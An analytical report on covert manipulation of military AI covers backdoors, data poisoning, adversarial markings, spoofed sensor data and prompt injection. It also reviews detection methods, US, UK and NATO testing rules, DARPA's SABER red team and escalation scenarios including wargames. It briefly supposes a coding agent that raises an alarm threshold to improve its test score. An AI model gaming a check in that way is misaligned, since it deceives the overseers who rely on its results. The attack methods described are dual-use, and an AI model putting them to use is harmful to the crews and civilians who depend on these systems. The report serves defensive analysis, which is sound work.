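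Software can also screen individual inputs for triggers. One method, STRIP, blends an incoming image with several others and checks how the model labels each blend. The label usually changes from blend to blend if the image is ordinary, but tends to stay the same if it contains a strong trigger. STRIP could therefore flag an image of a bomber with a conspicuous patch that always makes the model output "airliner", but it might miss a weaker trigger that works only on certain aircraft.

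A second model, built by a different team from different data, offers a broader check. If the main model's supplier introduced a backdoor, the second model will probably still recognise the bomber, and the disagreement can alert the crew. Suppose both models sort 10,000 tracks a day into hostile and harmless, and each is wrong 1% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 200 tracks a day. If the crew fear that the main model has labelled an attacker harmless, they can start with the roughly 100 tracks that only the second model labels hostile.

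The second model would not help if the sensor receives a false signal, since both models would process the same false echo. It also would not help much if both teams trained their models on the same poisoned public dataset. TrojAI researchers tested a related method that needs no second supplier. They trained new "student" models to imitate a suspect model and measured how far the students differed from it. Altered models tended to differ detectably from their students.

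If a force suspects an alteration, it can roll the system back to an earlier version. This would remove a backdoor introduced by a recent update, provided the force has kept a clean copy where an intruder could not reach it, but not one that was in the base model from the beginning. An older model may also fail to recognise equipment or disguises that the adversary has introduced since. An adversary could exploit this by planting false evidence of tampering to try to provoke a rollback to a weaker version.

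A crew that regularly practices without the AI might also find an alteration, because the separate sensor data could show an aircraft that the altered software has been leaving off the fused display. Practice would not expose a spoofed radar echo, because that echo is in the raw data too. It is also an unreliable way to find a brief alteration. A crew that works without the software one day in 30 has about a 3% chance of doing so on the one day when a backdoor is active.

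Such practice is valuable mainly because it lets the crew switch the software off when they doubt it and still do their job. They would have to work more slowly and follow fewer tracks, so the force needs to know beforehand how many tracks they can handle. The force also has to keep the older displays, communication links and direct sensor feeds in working order, which may be hard to justify once a single fused system has replaced them.

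## What do military rules require, and are they carried out?

Separate sensor feeds, clean backup copies and regular test inputs take time and money, so a programme under pressure to deliver may skip them unless a rule requires them. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that select targets or help people select them. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, mandates a security policy for all the department's AI (Section 1512) and security requirements for the AI it acquires (Section 1513).

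| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover decision-support systems? | Only inside a weapon system | Yes, but not generative AI | Yes |
| Must testers try adversarial inputs? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, including evasion and data poisoning | The new policy must set testing standards |
| Who tests? | The military services | Test agencies, using data withheld from the developer | Left to the department |
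| What happens after an update? | Tests for lost safety features | Tests when the programme's own criteria call for them | Security measures throughout the life cycle |
| Who can waive it? | The deputy secretary, for the senior review only | The test director, for systems on an oversight list | Neither section provides for a waiver |

### Which systems do the rules cover?

Directive 3000.09 covers software that identifies, tracks and prioritises possible targets as part of a weapon system. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. The classifier in a Patriot battery is therefore covered, but the same classifier probably is not when it feeds a map at a headquarters, even if the commander there orders strikes based on that map.

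CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would presumably bring targeting software such as Maven under the directive, but it might still leave out missile warning, which is used to establish whether an attack is happening.

A revision may already have changed the directive's scope. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

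The testing manual has a much broader scope. It defines an AI-enabled system as any tool that works wholly or partly with AI, and it includes unusual programmes such as missile defence. A model that filters missile tracks would therefore be covered. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

As a result, the manual does not cover the language models that summarise intelligence reports, despite the risk of planted documents. It would not have applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident either. The 2026 act does cover language models, and its security policy has to address prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions for it to follow.

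### What do the tests have to include?

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to design AI in weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Tests must show that a weapon works against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive lists decoys, jamming and supply chain infiltration among possible causes of failure, so in principle it covers most of the methods described in earlier sections.

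However, the directive measures the risk of failure mainly by unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. That standard fits the Patriot shootings of 2003. It fits a hidden bomber much less well, because a battery that doesn't detect the bomber doesn't fire. The directive also covers misses by requiring weapons to function as intended, but it has far less on them.

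The manual more specifically requires survivability tests to include evasion, data poisoning, and attempts to learn about a system by questioning it and to extract information from it. These requirements appear in the rules for live-fire testing, which traditionally meant shooting at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive.

Several other provisions would help against covert alteration. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developer never sees. They must also consider the effects of compressing a model, which can activate a hidden backdoor. They also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which most of the experiments on military trust in AI did not measure.

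But the manual doesn't set a minimum number of attacks to test, a required attack strength or a pass mark. In principle, a programme could satisfy it by trying one simple form of data poisoning. A model containing a backdoor with a rare trigger could pass that test, as it could pass most others.

Under Section 1512 of the 2026 act, the department's policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation" (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Section 1513 adds data poisoning and insider threats (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

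The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning under Section 1512, but the law mentions it only in Section 1513. The difference could matter because Section 1513 concerns AI that the department acquires. If the department's own staff train a model on poisoned data, only the more general wording of Section 1512 clearly applies. Neither section mentions evasion or false sensor signals, though their lists of threats are not exhaustive.

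The act gave the department until 16 June 2026 (180 days) to put the Section 1512 policy in place, and until 31 August to report to Congress on how well its existing practices work. The act doesn't require the department to publish either document, so outsiders may be unable to learn the policy's requirements or the review's findings.

The same act provides for AI testing standards for common uses such as object detection and recognition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The law firm's list of criteria includes performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness. It omits resistance to deliberate attack, although "safety" or "trustworthiness" could be read to cover that.

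Trump's memorandum comes closest to naming covert alteration as a problem. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. It mentions contract clauses as one way to do this, but a clause that binds a supplier cannot stop somebody who breaks into the supplier's network and signs an altered update in the supplier's name.

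The memorandum also orders baseline security practices and standard test methods for AI across the national security agencies, including the intelligence services. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them for review. They may publish the test methods only "where appropriate", so the most relevant parts could remain classified.

### Who tests, and when do they test again?

Each American military service has an operational test agency that is separate from the office buying the system. Under the manual, the programme manager in the buying office must give these testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Contracts should also give them access to the model's weights, but the manual only tells testers to help shape the contract, so access depends on what the supplier agrees to. A commercial supplier may regard the weights as its most valuable secret, and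 without them the testers cannot use weight analysis.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' test agencies. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would judge whether weapons work. The office approves test plans for the systems on its oversight list and checks the results.

Both texts call for new tests after an update, but they leave a lot to judgement. Under Directive 3000.09, changes must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure critical safety features still work. An autonomous weapon that has passed a review by senior officials needs another one only if its algorithms, targets or mission "substantially differ" from what they approved. Retraining a classifier every month for the same mission might never count as a substantial difference.

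The manual requires the programme manager to write the criteria that trigger further testing. This makes some sense, because the manager knows the system and a full test after every minor change would be impractical. But programme managers are also responsible for cost and schedule, which gives them a reason to write criteria that trigger fewer tests.

A more basic problem is that a covert alteration will not trigger a retest under either text, because nobody files a change notice for it. The manual's best protection is its requirement to monitor systems in service, detect changes in the data and be able to return to an earlier version. Even these measures would probably miss an alteration that lowers only the scores given to real attacks.

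A newer instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, addresses changes made by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software.

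This would help with the hypothetical coding agent that raises an alarm threshold to improve its test score, but the reviewer would still have to notice one altered number in a possibly long list of changes. The record could also help investigators find other software the agent had worked on.

Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the department has also issued new rules for cyber tests during development. Finding an alteration at that stage costs less than finding it later, but those tests will miss any alteration introduced by a later update.

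### Who can waive the requirements?

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need senior review, but they still need testing, which is especially important because their crews have little time to catch an error.

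For systems on the oversight list, only the test director can approve exceptions to the manual. Since January 2026, however, a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly has been able to waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The directive and the manual are departmental rules rather than statutes, so the board can presumably waive much of what they require. It cannot waive the law, which requires operational tests of major weapon programmes before full production. But the law does not require those tests to include poisoned data. Software bought through the department's special software procedure also does not normally count as a major programme under the law.

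The 2026 act requires the department to have a security policy, so the board cannot waive that duty. It is less clear whether the board could waive an individual test that the policy requires, since the department writes the policy itself. Even if the board can waive a security test, that does not show that it ever has.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's main text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers decision-support systems. It has chapters on verification, security, suppliers and modifying systems in use. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice.

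A cover note makes even the compulsory parts less strict. It describes the document as the "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to comply are still in development. Under the note, teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply later. This is probably more useful than a rule that everybody ignores, but it also means that a British system may be in service before a required test has been done, with only a plan to do it later.

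Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer responsible for compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These appointments do not show that anyone has tested the systems by trying to deceive them. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing JSP 936. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the next review is due by November 2026.

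NATO's commitments are political. In its 2021 AI strategy, members agreed on six principles for responsible use. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. Under the same strategy, members should protect their AI from manipulation and sabotage and develop ways to stress-test it. A revised strategy in 2024 set the goal of an alliance-wide testing network.

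These commitments cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, but they do not specify which attacks to test against, who should do the testing or when to repeat it. Countries need no waiver from them, because each decides how to carry them out. This is awkward for an alliance that shares its threat picture, because false tracks from one member's radar network may reach the others through the common display, however well they have tested their own systems.

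### Advice that nobody has to follow

The most detailed public descriptions of these attacks are in voluntary guidance. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, updated in March 2025, sorts them by the attacker's aims, knowledge and access. Testers can use it as a common vocabulary and a list of attacks to try, but no armed force has to try them.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. It recommends recording where data came from, signing it digitally and checking that nobody has altered it since. These are sensible measures against the poisoning described earlier, but they would not detect data that was genuine but misleading from the beginning, as in the example of the transport aircraft with an unusual fitting.

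The US military has its own advice, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which helps testers during development.

Advice can become binding through contracts. Section 1513 requires the department to draw on existing NIST security documents and write the resulting practices into its purchasing rules. Contractors would then have to follow those practices. The department must also weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so Congress has not settled how strict the contracts should be.

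### SABER: attacking military AI in the field

In December 2024, the US Department of Defense's testing manual required testers to include evasion and data poisoning in their tests. Three months later, DARPA, the department's research agency, announced a programme to find out how to run such tests on battlefield systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that no well-developed capability exists to check deployed systems for these vulnerabilities. The department had therefore required tests that it could hardly carry out on equipment already in the field.

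The programme is called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate AI by controlling its input, but they have usually tested their attacks in simulations or in physical settings much tidier than a battlefield. DARPA concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

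This matches the published experiments with printed patches and radar reflectors. The premise does not imply that the risks are large. Attacks could be weaker in the field than in the laboratory, but a determined opponent could also combine several weak methods into a strong one.

Bastian is particularly interested in such combinations. In a hypothetical example, an attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model responds to a large, simple marking, then paint that marking on a vehicle. Unlike a printed patch, the marking could work at a distance. Testing poisoning and patches separately could miss this attack.

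DARPA's SABER program aims to build an exemplary red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The team is supposed to keep adding new attack techniques and try them, in a series of realistic exercises, on AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. The exercises also test the team's own tools. DARPA hopes the rest of the department will copy the approach when it buys, tests and maintains AI.

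Neither of DARPA's descriptions reports any results. The programme was designed to last 24 months and accepted proposals until May 2025, so it will probably run until at least mid-2027. Until then, its existence suggests that the department takes the problem seriously, but is weaker evidence that the department knows the answer.

SABER's choice of targets also limits what it can reveal about threat assessment. An autonomous vehicle has a perception pipeline much like the one in air defence, but the programme is not aimed at missile-warning centres or at language models that read intelligence reports. A successful attack on a drone's camera would be weak evidence about whether a planted document could mislead an analyst.

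### A smaller test office

In May 2025, before SABER could have produced anything, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the operational test office. The office would keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It previously had 94 people, according to MIT Technology Review. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

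The cuts reduced the number of people who check whether a test plan is demanding enough. They did not cancel any tests by themselves, because the services' own agencies run most of them. The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, at least two for every member of staff. With 46 people and the same list of programmes, that would rise to more than four each.

The office and the services may well have duplicated some work, though an outsider cannot easily judge how much. But testing against AI attacks is new work. The manual that introduced it was less than six months old. It calls for experts in AI and data, and gives the office the power to approve exceptions. With fewer people to examine each request for an exception, the office may have to rely more on what the programme tells it.

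### New models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy intended to turn the department into an "AI-first" fighting force. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and will treat a supplier's ability to support this as a primary criterion in future purchases. It will also measure how quickly its priority AI projects deploy, with monthly reports to a senior official.

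Most of the models with such public releases are language models and other generative AI, so the department wants to move fastest with the type of AI that its testing manual excludes. Other security checks still apply, including the formal approval that any software needs before it runs on a military network, but the strategy lists delays in granting that approval among the "blockers" to remove.

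The number of models makes this harder. Suppose the eight companies approved for the most highly classified networks each release four models a year. Testers would receive a new one about every 11 days and have to work on two or three at once to finish each within 30 days. Computers can run millions of automated tests in that time, but an exercise to test whether crews notice a wrong assessment takes far longer to organise.

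Because the 30 days begin with the public release, an adversary can start studying the model on the same day as the testers. If the company publishes the weights, the adversary has a complete copy. Otherwise, it can send the model questions and look for answers it can exploit. The military version will usually have additional training and different data, so an attack developed on the public version may not work on it.

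Fast replacement may remove a backdoor before the adversary can use it, unless the adversary can plant it again in each new version.

### Is delay the greater danger?

Hegseth argues that slow procedures also put soldiers at risk. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". When Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, presented the strategy, he said that speed decides who wins.

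There is a good case for this. In the war with Iran, a model that spent 30 days in testing would have been unavailable for most of the 38-day strike campaign. Delay can also make deception easier. Schuyler Moore's example of the tyres suggests that a force that needs months to approve a retrained model will keep using one the enemy already knows how to fool.

GAO reported in 2025 that major American weapon programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. This figure supports the general complaint that programmes are slow, but not the claim that testing is the cause. The average includes ships and aircraft, whose delays often come from design and production problems.

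Critics can accept all of this and still make their stronger objection, that the strategy treats testing as an obstacle like slow hiring, although testing also produces the information commanders need to decide how far to trust a system. The incentives also favor speed, because officials receive monthly figures on how fast the priority projects deploy, and those figures will not get worse if nobody carries out an attack test.

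A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let b be the benefit of having the new system for one day, L the loss from a serious failure, and r the amount by which more testing reduces the probability of that failure. Testing for another t days is worthwhile if:

r × L > t × b

Suppose more testing reduces the probability of failure by one percentage point. If a failure would do 10,000 times as much harm as the system does good in a day, up to 100 days of testing would be worth the delay. If it would do only 100 times as much harm, only one day would be. The department's argument is therefore convincing for software that drafts routine documents and much weaker for software that warns of a missile attack, but the same 30-day target applies to both.

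Nobody has published reliable values of r for military AI, and measuring them is part of SABER's purpose. The best available audit concerns ordinary cyber security. GAO reported in 2018 that testers had found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Some programme officials had believed their systems were secure and dismissed the results as unrealistic.

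GAO's audit is fairly strong evidence that independent testers find weaknesses that developers miss. But it also described a programme that had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, so testing alone does not make a system safer. The audit also predates current language models and did not examine backdoors or poisoned data.

The legal website Lawfare notes that Hegseth and Congress largely agree on AI cyber security, since his definition of responsible AI requires the military to use it securely. Lawfare is more doubtful about a separate framework for assessing AI, which the department may apply with less emphasis on safety than the law's wording suggests. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers by Courtney, a US Navy officer, covers both the 30-day requirement and the act's binding security duties. A manager has to satisfy both, but the security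 duties don't come with a set number of days.

Project Agincourt, a newer initiative, relies even more on experience in the field. Hegseth created it on 30 September 2026, and it is meant to lead to a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project's leaders write in a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems the department keeps. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

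Combat exposes many weaknesses that a test range does not, including unreliable parts and vulnerability to crude deception. But it is a poor way to find a backdoor, because an enemy could leave the backdoor inactive through several minor clashes. The system would then build up a good combat record, and commanders would trust it more.

The independence of testing is also in question. A Senate proposal for 2027 would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people who want to use a system would then also oversee its tests. They have a strong interest in getting equipment that works, but also in getting it soon.

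The House Armed Services Committee has its own proposals for 2027. One would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, and another would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. If Congress adopts the reporting programme, the department could count how often testers and crews find tampered or deceived systems, but not the alterations that nobody notices.

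## Could an undetected manipulation start or widen a war?

A false threat assessment can start a war only if somebody acts on it and the other side responds. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes three ways a crisis can end in nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, leaders use nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. In inadvertent escalation, a conventional operation has unintended consequences, for example because the other side mistakes it for the start of a nuclear attack. In accidental use, a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism leads to a launch that no leader decided on.

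Conventional wars can widen in the same three ways. Nobody has shown that a war ever began because someone secretly altered an AI system, so the pathways below are scenarios. History, theory and experiments support some of them better than others.

### Five pathways

Each pathway is a chain that leads to escalation only if every step happens:

P(escalation) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

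If a chain has four steps and each has a one-in-three chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is about 1%. If a crisis raises the chance of each step to one in two, the overall chance rises to about 6%. Nobody knows the real values, but if fear makes every step a little more likely, the overall risk grows by a much larger factor.

The most obvious pathway is a false warning that prompts a strike. An adversary inserts a threat that does not exist, comparison with other sources fails to expose it, and someone with the authority to strike acts before the warning is corrected. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, comparison with other sources exposed the error in time. This pathway is also less likely because a country rarely wants to look as if it is attacking its rival. But it might fake a threat only to distract the rival's crews or make the rival look like the aggressor,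 and misjudge how far the rival would go.

A raid hidden by manipulation could succeed and provoke a larger response than the attacker expected. The attacker makes the defender's system miss the raid, which does more damage than it otherwise would have. The defender's leaders learn that their displays showed no incoming attack, and they have to choose a response without knowing whether the system will show them the next one. Escalation can stop there if they have other sensors they still trust, or if the attacker convinces them that the raid is over.

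A manipulation meant for a local target could corrupt strategic warning. Suppose an attacker adds false aircraft to one province's air-defence network to draw fighters away from the border. The network passes its tracks to a national centre that also assesses nuclear threats, and the software there counts the false aircraft as evidence of a large bomber attack. The attacker may not have known that the network fed the national centre. The centre can prevent this error by checking local tracks against its own sensors before using them.

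Discovering a manipulation could also be dangerous. If technicians find that someone has altered a warning model but cannot tell what the change does, leaders might conclude that a rival is preparing to attack, and alert their forces or strike first. They may hold back if the technicians work out the purpose of the change in time, or if they remember that states often break into each other's networks without going on to attack.

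A third party could mislead one rival about another by forging evidence of an attack, or just by being caught in a network during a crisis between them. The victim might blame the rival it is already facing and retaliate before it identifies the real intruder. Acton (2020) describes a case of misplaced blame in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered an intrusion into its military networks. Officials "assumed" that Iraq was responsible, according to Richard Clarke, who worked at the White House, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

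### Entanglement

Several of these chains become more likely when conventional and nuclear forces share sensors and networks. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has studied this problem, which he calls entanglement. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses the term for any interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. For example, China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles.

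In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes how Russia might attack the American satellites during a war in Europe so that its conventional missiles could get past the missile defences there. In Washington, the attack would look like preparation for nuclear war. Acton and colleagues call this misinterpreted warning.

They describe two other dangers. A country that fears losing its nuclear forces may feel pressure to use them early, which is known as crisis instability. The second danger comes from US plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles, which the United States needs good intelligence to find. If it were losing that intelligence, its leaders might feel they had to act while they could still find the missiles.

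These arguments mostly concern open attacks on satellites and radars, but they also apply to covert alteration. Russia could alter the software that classifies a satellite's data so that a conventional missile looked harmless. If the Americans discovered the change, they would know that somebody had tampered with their nuclear warning system, but not that the intruder cared only about conventional missiles.

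Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, lists reasons why such "incidental attacks" are becoming more likely. More American systems serve both purposes, cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer backups, and Chinese, Russian and American war plans all include attacks on the other side's command and intelligence networks. He notes that much less is publicly known about how far Chinese and Russian systems have changed.

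Schneider adds that an attacker who corrupts one sensor achieves little, because modern forces have many different sensors and the attacker would need a separate way into each. But the sensors send their data to a few processing centres, where AI combines it for both conventional and nuclear purposes. She considers manipulated data more dangerous than an attack that shuts a centre down, because operators who discover the manipulation may stop trusting any of the centre's output.

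### Why spying looks like sabotage

Whether intruders want to copy a warning model or alter it, they first have to get into the network, stay hidden, find the right computer and gain access to the file. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that network operators often cannot distinguish an intrusion for espionage from one that prepares an attack. A state that discovers espionage might therefore strike first to prevent an attack that nobody had planned.

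Acton explains that there may not be enough time in a crisis to work out what a piece of malicious software can do. Even if investigators prove that the software only copies data, the intruder could use the same security weakness to send in something more destructive. Investigators would have to find and close that weakness to rule this out.

With AI, the line between spying and preparing an attack is even less clear. An intruder who only copies a model gains the full knowledge of it that white-box attacks require, and can then use the copy to develop a way to deceive the original. Spying on a warning model is therefore a useful first step towards defeating it, whatever the spies intended.

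A state can also fear hidden tampering when none has occurred. Acton points out that if a state believes its rival could attack its systems without leaving a trace, finding no evidence of an attack will not reassure it. Operators might blame a rival for a fault in an ageing computer, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible. Unlike a false missile warning, which ends when no missiles arrive, the suspicion that somebody has altered a model has no natural end.

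### The nuclear-command wargames

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence on how people might react. It reports a crisis game played by 580 people in 115 teams at the Naval War College, Stanford and elsewhere, including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and occupied the region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

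The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had secret cyber access to the neighbour's nuclear command, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned from their intelligence service that the neighbour had the same access to theirs. Others had both the access and the weakness, and the rest had neither.

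Many teams used the access. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with the access and no weakness used it, compared with roughly half that share of teams with both. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the access used it, as did 92% of teams with both. A little over 30% of the teams without any access still included such an attack in their second plan, although their briefing gave no indication that they could carry it out.

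No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. All of these teams had the secret access. Among teams with only the access, 21% used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that also had the weakness. If the researchers spread the 115 teams evenly across the groups, that is only about six teams and three teams, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, it is very unlikely that all nine or so would have had the access if it made no difference.

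The access seems to have made teams overconfident. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them intended to use a cyber attack on nuclear command. About half of those 39 planned to combine it with other means, such as air strikes. This supports the pathway in which a hidden attack provokes a larger response, because an attacker who trusts a secret advantage may start a conflict it would otherwise have avoided.

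Teams that learned of their own weakness mostly became more careful. Among players whose team had the weakness but no access, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work if needed. No team cited fear of the weakness in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

But many teams tried to get around the weakness by letting lower-ranking commanders launch or automating the launch. One team in the first scenario told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its command system, even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons. The team intended this as a deterrent, but it would have made a cyber attack, or perhaps a fault that looked like one, a reason for nuclear war.

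### What wargames can and cannot show

According to War on the Rocks, researchers use games to study this subject because no two nuclear-armed states have ever used the weapons on each other in a war. A game with random assignment can show whether one piece of information changes what people choose, and the players can explain their reasons. But players know that nobody will die, so their choices can't show how likely a war is.

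In the games run by Schneider and colleagues, the neighbour did not react between scenarios, so the results show a team's opening choices but not how two sides might provoke each other. Only 16% of players said they had nuclear expertise. The researchers deliberately made the access stronger than it would probably be in reality. The access also blocked launches rather than changing what the warning system reported, so a team that doubts its own threat assessment might behave differently.

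Other games are less relevant or provide weaker evidence. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, experienced national security professionals played crisis games in early 2023, and a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. This suggests that AI alone does not make people more aggressive, but the experiment varied the rival's AI, not the reliability of the players' own. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), interviews and a table-top exercise supported the idea that poisoned data could cause either paralysis or inadvertent escalation. Informed people therefore find both outcomes plausible, but the study does not show how often either would happen.

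Wargames with AI players are cheaper than games with people, but their results are even harder to interpret. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their models to escalate, as models had in earlier studies. In their first game, two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. If a change of set-up can reverse the result, such games are weak evidence of what a government would do. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues for more experiments with human players, which seems the better investment.

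### A crisis, hour by hour

In this invented example, two nuclear-armed neighbours, A and B, have been in a naval standoff for three days. A uses an AI model to judge whether B is preparing an attack, based on satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages. The model has been reporting nothing unusual.

At 06:00, a routine check finds that the model file no longer matches its recorded checksum. Somebody changed it eleven weeks ago. The technicians can't tell what the change does, and they find no record of an authorised update.

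By 07:00, A's officers have to decide how to interpret the lack of a warning from the model. Suppose that without the model they would estimate a 5% chance that B is preparing an attack. An intact model gives no warning in 95% of cases without preparations and in 10% of cases with them, so the lack of a warning lowers their estimate to about 0.6%. If there is a 50% chance that the altered model hides all preparations, the estimate is instead about 3%. That is about five times as high, although B has done nothing new. The officers' estimate may be higher still, because B would have more reason to alter the model if it were planning an attack.

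At 08:00, they check the separate sensor data. The satellites have detected no launches, which suggests that no missile attack is under way. But the model was mainly used to recognise preparations for an attack, and the signs of those are scattered across thousands of images and messages. Analysts go through these by hand, starting with B's missile bases.

At 10:00, A's leaders meet. The technicians have found software that copied the model to an outside computer, which suggests spying. They do not yet know whether the same intruder also changed how the model scores threats, or whether the intruder was B. The leaders order their mobile missile launchers to leave their bases as a precaution.

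At 12:00, B's satellites photograph the launchers on the road. B does not know about the altered file, and A does not want to reveal that its warning system may be unreliable. To B's leaders, the obvious explanation is that A is getting ready to attack. B puts its bombers on alert.

At 13:00, A's analysts notice the bombers. B's alert was a response to A's own decision three hours earlier, but the analysts had been looking for preparations, and finding some seems to confirm that B tampered with the model to hide them.

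At 18:00, the technicians finish running eleven weeks of stored data through a clean copy of the model. Its outputs are almost identical to those of the altered version, so the altered version has probably not hidden anything so far, though it could still contain a backdoor that has not been triggered. The leaders now have good reason to calm down, but launchers are in the forest, bombers are on alert across the border, and the public has seen pictures of both.

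### Wait, disperse, delegate or strike?

If A had waited eight hours after the meeting, it would have had its technicians' result. The risk of waiting depends on what A would lose if B really attacked. A country with missile submarines at sea can take that risk, because it could still retaliate after losing its bases. Acton notes that only the crew of an American missile submarine knows its position on patrol, so an intruder in the command network could not learn it. A country that keeps all its missiles at a few known bases has much less time to decide.

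Dispersing the missiles is an attractive compromise because it protects them and leaves the final decision open. But the rival can see the missiles move, and Acton and colleagues warn that the United States could mistake China's dispersal of its missiles for preparation to use them. Dispersal may also protect the missiles less than A's leaders think. If A's command network tracks the launchers after they leave, the intruder may be able to read their new positions. Acton therefore suggests that militaries consider not tracking them.

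Delegating launch authority helps if A's leaders might be unable to send an order, but in the example they can send orders and do not know what to believe. Local commanders would have the same doubtful information, or less of it, and might mistake a broken communications link for an attack. Delegation would also allow more people to start a nuclear war. Acton says the United States no longer delegates launch authority in this way.

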